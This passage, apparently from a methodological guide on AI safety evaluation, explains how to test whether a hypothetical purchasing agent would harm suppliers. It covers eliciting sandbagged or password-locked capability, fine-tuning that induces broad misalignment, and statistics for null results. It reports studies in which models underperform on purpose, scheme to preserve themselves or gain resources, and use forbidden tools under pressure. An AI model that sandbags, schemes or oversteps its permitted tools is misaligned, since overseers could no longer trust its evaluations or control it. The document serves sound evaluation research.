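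Le and colleagues measured recovery as a share of the gap between a model's scores with and without the password:

recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the performance gap on eleven ordinary password-locked models, but at most 19% on a circuit-broken one. The circuit-broken model scored almost as well as the original when given the password, so it still had the skill, and a tester would have been wrong to take the failure of fine-tuning as proof of inability.

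Results also vary widely between training runs. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four models to underperform on multiple-choice tests, then fine-tuned them on a few correct answers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of MMLU scores, in per cent, across five training runs.

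| Model | Before | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 68.1 ± 9.4 | 69.9 ± 1.8 | 67.9 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 63.6 ± 19.3 | 66.0 ± 13.1 | 73.8 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 62.4 ± 7.4 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B* | 16.5 | 74.5 ± 11.6 | Not reported | Not reported |

*Trained with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.

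If a tester had fine-tuned Qwen on four demonstrations only once, an unlucky run could have made it look much less able than it was. Putting five worked examples in its prompt instead gave 73.0%, better than the average for fine-tuning on four demonstrations. The tester should therefore fine-tune several copies and not assume that a fine-tuned model will beat a well-prompted one.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Fine-tuning all the weights produced scores of only 28% and 18%. Starting the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly produced 57% and 50%. Their own method, which trains only a few selected parts of the model, scored about 52% on both. The demonstrations came from MMLU, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues had locked these models on questions about hazardous knowledge, so this mismatch may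 explain some of the failure.

Deliberately hidden skill is probably easier to recover than skill that nobody has ever brought out. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each locked model to answer well with the password and poorly without it in the same training, so the model could already answer well, and the lock could be a simple rule about a password. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The purchasing agent may have the parts of the skill without ever having combined them. One demonstration might be enough to make it combine them, but the password experiments don't establish that.

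### Reading a training curve

During fine-tuning, the tester saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and scores each one on tasks outside the training set. A training curve plots these scores against the amount of training.

Suppose the purchasing agent succeeds in 15% of unseen tasks before training, 31% after 50 demonstrations, 44% after 100 and 58% after 200. The score is still rising at the last checkpoint, so 58% is a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve. If the agent then fails to reroute in the harm test, the cause may still be a lack of skill. If the score is 59% after 400 demonstrations and 58% after 800, this kind of training has probably reached its limit, though different demonstrations might still help.

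Performance that stays flat early in fine-tuning may still rise later. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a model that withheld its answers to hard problems and resisted attempts to recover them. When they trained it on unrelated conversations, it answered at most 14% of the hard problems correctly through 384 training steps, then 40% at 512. With more training, its output became incoherent, and its score on easy problems fell from 92% to 69% and then 41%. A tester who stopped at 384 steps would have missed the skill, and one who used only the final checkpoint would have tested a broken model. Testers can detect such damage by including some tasks that the agent could already do.

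As when tuning prompts, the tester should choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and report its score on another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), evaluators trained models on one correct demonstration and picked the checkpoint with the largest gain on the evaluation itself. This recovered all the performance that other researchers had hidden. But one model gained about 35 percentage points on a task where the password that unlocked its hidden performance added only 13, and some models with no hidden performance gained 10. So the size of a gain doesn't show how much skill the model had been hiding.

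A rising performance curve doesn't show whether training brought out an existing skill or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that both can start from the same score and improve with more data. A large gain from a few examples suggests that the skill was already there, because eliciting it may take very little data. The training method doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) says that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own, while reward training may only amplify what it could already do.

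In the rerouting test, the tester wants to rule out inability as the reason for a null result. A newly taught skill does that as well as an old one, provided that the agent's aims are unchanged. Whether the skill is new matters if the trained agent does ruin the firm. If training taught it how, the original agent may have been unable to do it, and the result is a warning about what a more skilled successor might do.

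### Training the purchasing agent

The agent should practise getting round obstacles to harmless goals, and never practise ruining suppliers. An agent trained to ruin suppliers would probably do so in the harm test even if it had no such tendency before. Each training task needs a goal, a first route to it, an obstacle that blocks that route, and a second route that the instructions don't mention. The agent might have to get a manual translated when the usual translator is ill, or hold a fire drill when the yard is flooded. As with the tasks for tuning prompts, none should involve payment dates, and the tax task should be held out.

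Taylor and colleagues give a reason to check that the skill carries over to the unseen task. One of their models underperformed on many kinds of task, and training it on one usually improved the others. Another underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks didn't improve its performance on those exercises. The tester can verify that the purchasing agent's new skill carries over to the tax task, but can't be sure that it also carries over to the harm test.

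The tester trains a second copy, the comparison model, on the same number of records of the same length, with the same tools and settings but no obstacles to work around. The tasks are booking available rooms and filing delivery notes. The tester then runs both trained copies and the original agent through the tax task and the harm test, using the prompts and budget settled earlier.

The comparison model is needed because harmless training can have harmful effects. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of an agent using tools, then placed it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

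| Training records | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

None of the records taught the model to leak anything. Removing the harmful steps from them made almost no difference, so a tester who needs harmless training data should not write stories of ruined suppliers and then delete those steps. The same model should write the records for both copies, because records written by Gemini had a larger effect than records written by Claude on identical tasks. Dixit tested only one model and mostly used single prompts, and other tests found no scheming, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

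Some harmless demonstrations are also worth leaving out. Those that exploit software faults could make the agent less careful about rules, and those that show giving up or asking permission could train it not to try another route. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when training a model on innocent requests it initially refuses also makes it more willing to comply with harmful ones. If the agent objects to a training task, the tester should replace the task.

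### What the possible results mean

The table assumes that the untouched agent does badly on the tax task and never reroutes in the harm test.

| Tax task after training | Harm test after training | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rerouting-trained copy improves | Neither copy reroutes | Lack of skill is now a much weaker explanation for the null result |
| Only the rerouting-trained copy improves | Only that copy reroutes | The agent may have had the aim but lacked the skill, or the training may have made it keener to get round blocks |
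| Only the rerouting-trained copy improves | Both reroute about equally often | Fine-tuning in general probably changed the agent's behaviour |
| Both copies improve about equally | Both reroute about equally often | Even unrelated training brought out skill, so a change in skill and a change in aims are both possible |
| Neither copy improves | Neither copy reroutes | The training failed, and the null result is no stronger than before |

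If neither copy improves on the tax task but one reroutes in the harm test, the two tasks are probably a poor match, or the training changed the agent's aims.

Real results will be less tidy. Suppose that, in 100 runs each, the untouched agent never pays late in a way that threatens the firm, the comparison model does so 6 times, and the rerouting-trained copy does so 20 times. General effects of fine-tuning could explain about 6 of the 20 points. The other 14 probably come from practice at getting round obstacles, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand. That figure covers only chance differences between runs of the same two copies. Training results also vary, so the tester should train several copies of each kind before relying on the gap.

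Evaluators can also use the comparison model to measure how much skill the training removed. In the experiments by Finke and colleagues, unrelated training raised a password-locked model's score on hard problems from 0.7% to 31.4%. The same training lowered the original, unlocked model's score from 71.2% to 32.0%. Because the two models scored almost the same after training, the training had removed nearly all the effect of the lock, but it had also damaged the underlying skill. If the locked model were compared only with the original model's score before training, it would seem to have recovered less than half of the skill.

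### Whether training changed the agent's aims

An agent that reroutes only after fine-tuning may have acquired its aim from the training. Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave far outside that task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then showed disturbing behaviour unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. Practice at moving a fire drill is much more innocent than practice at writing insecure code, but harmless training can also make a model more likely to carry out harmful tasks. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), training Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless coding tasks raised its success on a set of ordinary agent tasks by 33%, but the model also completed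 28% more of the harmful tasks in another test and refused 17% fewer.

A general safety test may not detect such a change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment that follows narrow training as broad but uneven across test questions. In Dixit's experiments, scores on general safety benchmarks worsened by similar amounts in all the trained models, although the models leaked at very different rates. The comparison model is more useful because it takes the same harm test. If it behaves like the untouched agent, fine-tuning as such probably didn't cause the rerouting.

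However, it can't rule out that the rerouting practice changed the agent's attitude. An agent that has overcome a hundred obstacles may treat the minimum order as one more, and pay late to save money without caring whether the firm survives. A third copy can help separate attitude from skill. The tester trains it on the same obstacles but names the second route in the instructions, so that it practises carrying on after a block without searching for a way round. If this copy still does badly on the tax task but reroutes in the harm test as often as the fully trained one, a new attitude is the more likely cause.

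The tester can also give the original agent, without fine-tuning, the choice described earlier between paying on day 10 and day 60. If its choices already suggest that it has the aim, fine-tuning probably didn't create it.

Training can remove an aim as well as create one. Finke and colleagues found that training on unrelated conversations was very effective at stopping models from deliberately underperforming, including some that had resisted prompting. Practice at pleasant office tasks might similarly weaken an agent's wish to ruin the firm. The trained copy and the comparison model would then both leave the firm alone, and the trained copy would do well on the tax task, so the results would look the same as if the agent had never had the aim. To check for this, the tester can give another copy the aim, put it through the same training and see whether the aim survives. However, an aim that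 researchers have just added may be easier to remove than one the agent already had.

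## Keeping elicitation from creating the aim it looks for

Fine-tuning or a sentence in a prompt can give an agent an aim it didn't have before. If the purchasing agent leaves the small firm alone and the tester keeps rewriting the scenario until the agent ruins the firm, the tester may have uncovered an existing aim or supplied a new one.

Testers can show that a model is capable of something by trying prompts until one works, provided that the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The same method proves little about the model's propensity to cause harm, since a model that follows instructions may ruin a supplier simply because the prompt seems to call for it.

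### Sorting changes by what they add

Before changing the harm test, the tester should ask whether the change makes the agent better at finding a second route or gives it a reason to take one.

| Change | What it adds |
|---|---|
| A spreadsheet, a notes file or a larger token budget | Skill |
| An example of a correct tool call from unrelated work | Skill |
| An instruction to drive the firm out of business | An aim |
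| A warning that the company will replace the agent unless costs fall this week | Pressure |
| A hint that paying late would finish the firm off | Skill, and possibly an aim |
| Permission to act without asking anyone | Skill, and possibly a licence to do harm |

Pressure makes an existing goal more urgent, so the agent may accept a harm it would otherwise avoid. The hint about late payment is harder to classify because it supplies a connection the agent might not have made, but the agent may also read it as a suggestion.

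An experiment can help when it is unclear whether a prompt adds skill or an aim. The choice between paying on day 10 and day 60, described earlier, takes almost no planning if the menu states the consequences, so extra skill should barely affect it. If a new prompt raises the agent's success on the tax task from 25% to 45%, but the agent still picks day 60 for the struggling firm in 2% of runs, the prompt has probably added skill. If the tax score stays at 25% but the day-60 choices rise to 20%, the prompt has added an aim or pressure. If both rise, the tester should leave the prompt out of the harm test, or run the test with and without it and report both results.

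### How the search for a working scenario can mislead

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI (2026) faced this problem in *Propensity Inference*, a study of what makes language models take actions that people would disapprove of. They built 11 simulated workplaces, some of them variations on one another, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one workplace, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a spam filter can bury a security alert about AI.

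The researchers typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of these scenarios, so they had to alter them to get something to study. They believe this is common in research on misaligned AI. It risks circular analysis, where researchers select a scenario because it produces a result and then treat the result as a discovery about the model.

In their example, researchers test a model in a scenario where it faces being discontinued. They see no misbehaviour, so they revise the scenario until they do. Then they remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. This could happen even if the model wasn't protecting itself, because the researchers chose that version for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour with the threat present, and an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

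The effect can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose the threat makes no difference, and the model misbehaves in 2% of runs whatever the scenario says. A tester writes 40 versions with the threat and runs each one 20 times. There is about a 92% chance that at least one version will produce two or more cases of misbehaviour, a rate of 10% or higher. If the tester removes the threat from that version and runs it again, the expected rate is 2%, so the threat would seem to have multiplied the misbehaviour by at least five.

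Running the winning version again with the threat still in place would reveal this mistake, but not a subtler one. The winning version may produce more misbehaviour only because its wording happens to combine with the threat in a particular way. Almost any change might then lower the rate. A tester can check for this by making another change of about the same size, such as giving the company a new name and history, and seeing whether that also lowers the rate.

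Järviniemi and colleagues chose 12 features of the scenarios to vary and tested each revision on random combinations of them. They looked for revisions that raised the average rate across all the combinations, so working well with a threat was not enough for a revision to be chosen. They also picked the models for these trials at random, to avoid fitting the scenarios to one model. In the purchasing case, the tester would try each revision both with a firm that late payment would ruin and with one that could easily survive it.

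These precautions make comparisons between versions of a scenario fairer. But as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, the scenarios are still not typical of ordinary work, so the raw rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in real jobs.

### What made the models misbehave

Six of the 12 features were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing goals of its own. They included a conflict between the agent's goals and those of the people around it, a threat to the agent, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about acting independently.

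The researchers set the features independently of one another and fitted the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where p is the chance of misbehaviour, b is a starting level for that model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only about 1.2, although both are rises of four percentage points. Using odds keeps a large relative change in a rare behaviour from looking trivial.

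Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what all 12 features explained. When the researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, they found no clear trend in how much the strategic features mattered. If the more capable models had been hiding aims that weaker ones lacked the skill to pursue, we might expect strategic features to matter more as capability rose. The lack of a clear trend is slight evidence against that idea, but the groups also differed in how companies had trained them, and the researchers don't consider their findings about trends conclusive. The most capable group included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

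The effect of one strategic feature, a conflict of goals, did grow fairly consistently with model capability, and it was especially large in the newest Claude models. Much of this came from a scenario where a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When there was a conflict, the Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. The scoring rule counts this as misbehaviour, but a careful assistant might do the same when the stakes are higher.

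The result most relevant to rerouting is that whether misbehaving would work made little difference to what the models did. An agent that wants an outcome should care a great deal about whether its actions would achieve it. Järviniemi and colleagues take this result as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions. They also warn that the scenarios often included only subtle mentions of the chances of success, but several paragraphs about conflicts and threats, and that they don't know what the models believed about those chances.

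Instructions about acting independently had one of the largest effects. A tester who tells the agent to act without asking, as the tax task may require, should therefore run each of the two tests both with and without that instruction. If the purchasing agent pays late only when told to act on its own, the instruction partly explains the late payment.

### What other researchers added

In three other recent studies, misbehaviour rose sharply when researchers added pressure, a goal or hints. What the rise can show about a model's own aims depends on what they added.

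*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a harmless task and two tools that could supposedly complete it. The instructions warned against using one tool and described the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, so the agent could finish only by using the forbidden one. If the agent didn't use it, the researchers sent up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, lost revenue or the agent's possible replacement. Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without these messages and 46.9% with them.

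Like a rerouting test, this set-up blocks one route and leaves another open, but the agent's goal is harmless and the damage is a side effect of the second route. An agent that takes the second route shows that it will accept a harm to finish its work. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the agent was aiming at the harm.

The messages also gave the agent more chances to use the forbidden tool. Each one started a new round of up to 12 turns, so a full run had 13 rounds, while the baseline had one. GPT-4o used the tool in 4.7% of scenarios in the baseline and 46.1% with the messages. With the same 4.7% chance in each of 13 rounds, its total would have been 1 − 0.953¹³, or about 47%. Repetition alone could therefore explain GPT-4o's whole increase. It can't explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's increase from 3.7% to 77.8%, because 13 rounds with a 3.7% chance in each would give at most about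 39%. The evaluation lacked a comparison run with 12 neutral messages, such as polite requests for an update.

Some of the increase came from the tools' names, not from pressure. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools innocent names but kept the warnings, the average rate under pressure rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. For example, they changed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The new name removed a reminder that the action was wrong, without giving the agent a new skill or goal. A tester who renames the payment tool between the tax task and the harm test could change the result in the same way.

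In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the people in charge don't share. According to a summary by Elstner, one of the researchers, they placed agents in four realistic settings where scheming could help the agents preserve themselves or gain resources. The baseline rate of scheming was close to zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which schemed at a rate of 3% in one setting.

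The researchers then added short passages to the prompt. Passages they had designed to encourage initiative and the pursuit of goals could produce high rates of scheming, while passages from scaffolds in commercial use rarely did. A tester might add either kind in the hope of getting better work out of an agent. For the purchasing agent, the wording from the manufacturer's own scaffold is the safer choice.

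*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when the prompt itself assigns a long-term goal that conflicts with their ordinary task. In one of its 400 scenarios, an agent auditing a bank's security is told that its long-term goal is to gain lasting access to the bank's systems so that the bank will keep using the agent. Without an assigned goal, a hint or other additions, the agents schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. With only a goal added, the four models for which the researchers give numbers schemed in 74% to 81% of runs.

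Ruan and colleagues also tested hints about how to pursue the goal. When they replaced a light hint with a detailed one, the rate rose from 77% to 96% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 71% to 98% for its o1, but only from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude that the OpenAI models needed more help to turn the goal into covert action. That may be right, but a detailed hint provides both a method and encouragement to use it. To separate the two effects, they would have needed equally detailed hints for a harmless purpose.

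There are two reasons to distrust the exact rates. First, the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint, so they selected for scenarios where those additions worked. This selection widens the gap, though it probably doesn't explain most of the more than 40 points. Second, an automated judge labelled the runs. Compared with human labels, it was 83.03% accurate, 83.03% of the runs it flagged were scheming, and it missed no cases. These figures can all be true only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, including those people considered innocent. It did clear most of the runs without an assigned goal, but some of the 22% to 32% it flagged may still be false alarms.

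| Study | Addition | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Up to 12 urgent messages | 18.6% | 46.9% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Innocent tool names, with the messages still in place | 46.9% | 64.2% |
| Hopman and colleagues | Prompt passages designed to induce scheming | Near zero | High in some cases |
| Hopman and colleagues | Prompt passages from commercial scaffolds | Near zero | Rarely high |
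| Ruan and colleagues | An assigned goal | 22–32% | 74–81% |
| Ruan and colleagues | A detailed hint in place of a light one (o1) | 71% | 98% |

The rates in different studies aren't comparable because the researchers counted different behaviours in very different scenarios. Even within a single study, none of the rises shows that a model already had an aim and lacked only the skill to act on it, because the additions gave the agents a goal, pressure, a method or fewer reminders that the action was wrong. For the purchasing agent, an assigned goal would be a prompt telling it to get rid of small suppliers. If it then paid them late, the tester would have learned that it follows such prompts and knows how to carry them out.

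### The complaint that this research lacks controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would learn to form sentences. When he reviewed the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the appropriate signs. Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI researchers make a similar mistake when they build elaborate stories that steer a model towards misbehaving and then report the misbehaviour as a finding about the model.

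Summerfield and colleagues argue that many of the studies rely on anecdotes and lack clear hypotheses or adequate control conditions. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed or trained models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. Summerfield and colleagues note that this result fits a more mundane explanation, that models tend to follow instructions. They also suggest retelling alarming scenarios with a harmless subject. A model that wavers between finishing its work and obeying a shutdown order may waver in the same way when told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better.

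The test of the purchasing agent also needs a control of this kind. The tester could impose a minimum order for printer paper and see whether the agent looks for ways round that too. If the agent gets round every obstacle, then getting round the one that protects the small firm is only weak evidence that it aims to harm the firm.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that a single striking case is not enough evidence, even when the worst outcome would be catastrophic. A tennis player who calls one ball out when it was in may have made a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls suggests cheating. They accept that early, less rigorous reports are sometimes justified because AI is advancing so quickly. They also expect the objection that following instructions can itself lead to scheming. They agree that this could cause harm but consider it much less worrying than a model that forms harmful goals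 without being told to. An agent that ruins suppliers is a hazard for the manufacturer whether it acts on a careless prompt or on its own aim, but rewriting the prompt might fix the first problem, while an agent with its own aim would probably need retraining or replacing.

*Propensity Inference* is in part a constructive reply to this criticism, which it cites. Järviniemi and colleagues registered their research questions in advance, varied the features independently and compared many models. This answers much of the complaint about controls but, as they acknowledge, not the complaint about theory. They measured behaviour without an explicit account of what the models believed or what outcomes the models were pursuing, so they can't say whether the misbehaviour came from goals.

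The criticism is mostly about false alarms, but missing controls weaken null results just as much. If a tester reports that the purchasing agent never rerouted, but never tried a matched harmless task, that report is also only an anecdote.

### Making "under-elicited" a claim that can fail

Someone who distrusts a null result can always say that the testers didn't try hard enough. If the testers add better tools and still see nothing, the skeptic can say they may have needed a larger budget, and after that, fine-tuning. Used this way, "under-elicited" fits every possible null result, so it doesn't help explain why any particular one occurred.

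We can test whether the agent wants the firm ruined and lacks only the skill by making it more skilled without adding an aim or pressure. If so, harmful rerouting should become more common as its skill improves. If the agent doesn't want the firm ruined, harmful rerouting should stay flat while its performance on the matched harmless task improves.

A simple model makes the prediction precise. Let s be the agent's success rate on the matched task and w the share of runs in which it tries to ruin the firm. If the match is good, the expected rate of harmful rerouting is

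h = w × s.

Suppose the tester raises the agent's skill in three stages and does 50 runs of the harm test with each set-up.

| Set-up | Tax task (s) | Harmful rerouting if w = 0.5 | Harmful rerouting if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Repaired tools | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Larger token budget | 45% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Practice at harmless rerouting | 70% | 35% | 0% |

An agent that tried half the time would produce about 39 harmful reroutes in the 200 runs. If the tester sees none, they can rule out that hypothesis, but not a much weaker want. An agent that tried 2% of the time (w = 0.02) would produce 1.6 on average, and there is about a 21% chance that the tester would see none.

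A critic who thinks the agent avoided the harm only because it lacked a skill has to name that skill, and a harmless task that measures it, before seeing the new results. For example, the critic might say that the agent doesn't understand how payment dates affect a firm's cash. The tester then tries to improve that understanding and measures it with the harmless task. If the score improves but harmful rerouting stays at zero, this version of the objection has failed. The critic can then name another skill, but can't just say that the tester should try harder. If the score doesn't improve, the objection stands for now.

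An agent that only wants to cut costs will also discover late payment as it becomes more skilled, so a rise in late payments to a struggling supplier doesn't prove that the agent wants to ruin it. To help distinguish the two aims, the tester can add a second supplier with similar invoices but plenty of cash. Suppose late payments to the struggling supplier rise from 2% to 30% as the agent gains skill. If late payments to the rich supplier rise from 2% to 29%, the agent is probably trying to save money. If they stay at 2%, an aim to ruin the struggling supplier becomes a much better explanation. The tester must also check that adding the skill didn't give the agent a new aim, which is a particular risk with fine-tuning.

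A flat line can mislead if the two tasks are badly matched. It can also mislead if the agent holds back because it recognises the test or might get caught, since extra skill would not remove either reason.

Existing comparisons between models can't replace this test. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation, about 0.10, between models' general ability and their results. But the forbidden tool in their scenarios needed no inputs and the instructions named it, so a more skilled model had little advantage. Different models may also have different aims. The tester needs to raise the skill of a single model while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

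### Whether inconsistent failures spoil the prediction

The prediction assumes that an agent with an aim pursues it more successfully as it becomes more skilled. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, raise the possibility that capable agents will often fail in ways that serve no goal at all. They split a model's errors on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same when the model repeats the task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

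The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as inconsistent or more so.

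Long runs could therefore produce both false positives and false negatives in the rerouting test. An agent with no interest in the firm might pay it late by accident, and a larger budget gives it more time to do so. An agent that does want the ruin might lose track of it in most runs and reroute in only a few. Comparison with the supplier that has plenty of cash helps identify the accidents, because they should affect both suppliers about equally. The matched task should reveal an agent that loses track, because it would lose track of the tax limit too.

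Error-incoherence is not a measure of whether an agent has an aim. Suppose the only outcome is whether the firm is ruined, the correct outcome is that it survives, and the agent ruins it in a share p of runs. Using squared errors, the error is p, bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p), so

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

An agent that ruins the firm in 10% of runs scores 0.9 whether it does so on purpose or by mistake. Testing the agent with several firms makes the score more informative. An agent that ruins each of ten firms in 10% of runs still scores 0.9. If it instead ruins one firm every time and never harms the others, the overall rate is still 10%, but the score is 0, and the tester has good reason to ask what is different about that firm.

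Even perfectly consistent harm may come from a lack of skill. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post by the forum user RobertM, objects that Hägele and colleagues treat bias that comes from inability as if it came from propensity. A purchasing agent that always misreads the date format will pay late every time without wanting to. In the comments, the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment, but they maintained that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would make consistent errors.

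The cause of the link with longer reasoning is also somewhat uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more of a question's possible answers look plausible than a short one can. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

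None of this contradicts the prediction about hidden wants. The measure is the share of the remaining error that is inconsistent, and the Qwen3 models' total error fell as they grew, so they reached their assigned goals more often. A more skilled agent would probably also get further with a goal nobody assigned, although the study can't confirm that. Hägele and colleagues note that measuring bias requires a well-defined target, which limits what they can say about hidden objectives. The purchasing agent's tester can reduce the remaining uncertainty by comparing runs of similar length. Otherwise, late payments might rise after a budget increase only because the agent had more time to make mistakes.

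## Deciding how many attempts are enough

Suppose the tester has improved the set-up, checked that the changes gave the agent no new aim, and run the harm test ten times. The purchasing agent leaves the small firm alone every time. An agent that ruined the firm in one run out of fifty would also leave it alone in all ten runs 82% of the time, so ten runs are far too few to rule that agent out.

### What a clean record can rule out

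Let p be the chance that a single run ends in harmful rerouting. One run shows nothing with chance 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, n runs all show nothing with chance

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the agent ruins the firm in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, a tester who does 100 runs has a 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs n runs, where 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 runs.

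After a null result, the tester wants to work in the other direction and find out how large p could still be. The usual convention is to keep every value of p that would produce a clean record at least 5% of the time. The largest of them solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
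| 100 | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

A tester who always calculates the bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of tests. Above about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound.

The more often the agent will face the same situation in real work, the lower the bound needs to be. If the manufacturer buys from 2,000 small firms, 1,000 clean runs are still compatible with a rate of 0.30%, which would ruin about six of them. To get the bound below one firm in 2,000, the tester needs 5,990 clean runs, which would cost about $60,000 at $10 a run, as in AISI's hacking tests.

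Records with no failures also make it hard to tell whether a change to a model has helped. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a small open model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and the fine-tuned model typically produced no failures, so both failure rates were probably below 0.15%, but nobody could tell which was lower. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

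To use fewer attempts, they make the failure common, measure its rate, and work back to the rate in the real model. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities, and keep going in that direction until failures are frequent. From one batch of failures they estimate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate is changing, then extend a straight line with that slope back to the real model. In 37 of 41 cases the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. About 1,000 labelled attempts were enough for rates as low as one in 100,000. But the method needs the token probabilities of two versions of the model, which a manufacturer renting its model from a developer may not have. The failures tested were also short pieces of code, and a straight line may not fit failures that occur over weeks of handling invoices.

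### Many runs of one scenario or a few runs of many

The formula assumes independent runs. When a tester repeats one scenario, the model's random choices differ each time, but the firm, the messages and the wording of the minimum-order notice stay the same. If one of those details discourages the agent from paying late, it will do so in every run.

Suppose the agent would ruin a supplier in only 5% of scenarios, perhaps those in which the bankrupt firm's machines would be sold cheaply. A tester who picks one scenario at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 95% chance of picking one outside that 5%, and will then see no harm. The bound of 0.30% is correct for that scenario but doesn't apply to any other. If the tester instead makes the same number of runs across 50 random scenarios, with 20 runs each, the chance that none of them is among the 5% is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

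This assumes that a live scenario nearly always shows the behaviour within 20 runs. More generally, if a share q of scenarios is live and each run of a live one shows the behaviour with chance p, a test of m scenarios with k runs each misses it with chance

(1 − q × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ))ᵐ.

If 5% of scenarios can trigger the behaviour (q) and each run of such a scenario has a 20% chance of triggering it (p), a test of 50 scenarios with 20 runs each has an 8% chance of missing the behaviour. If p is 2% instead, a scenario that can trigger the behaviour will fail to do so in all 20 runs about two times in three, and the chance that the whole test misses it rises to 43%.

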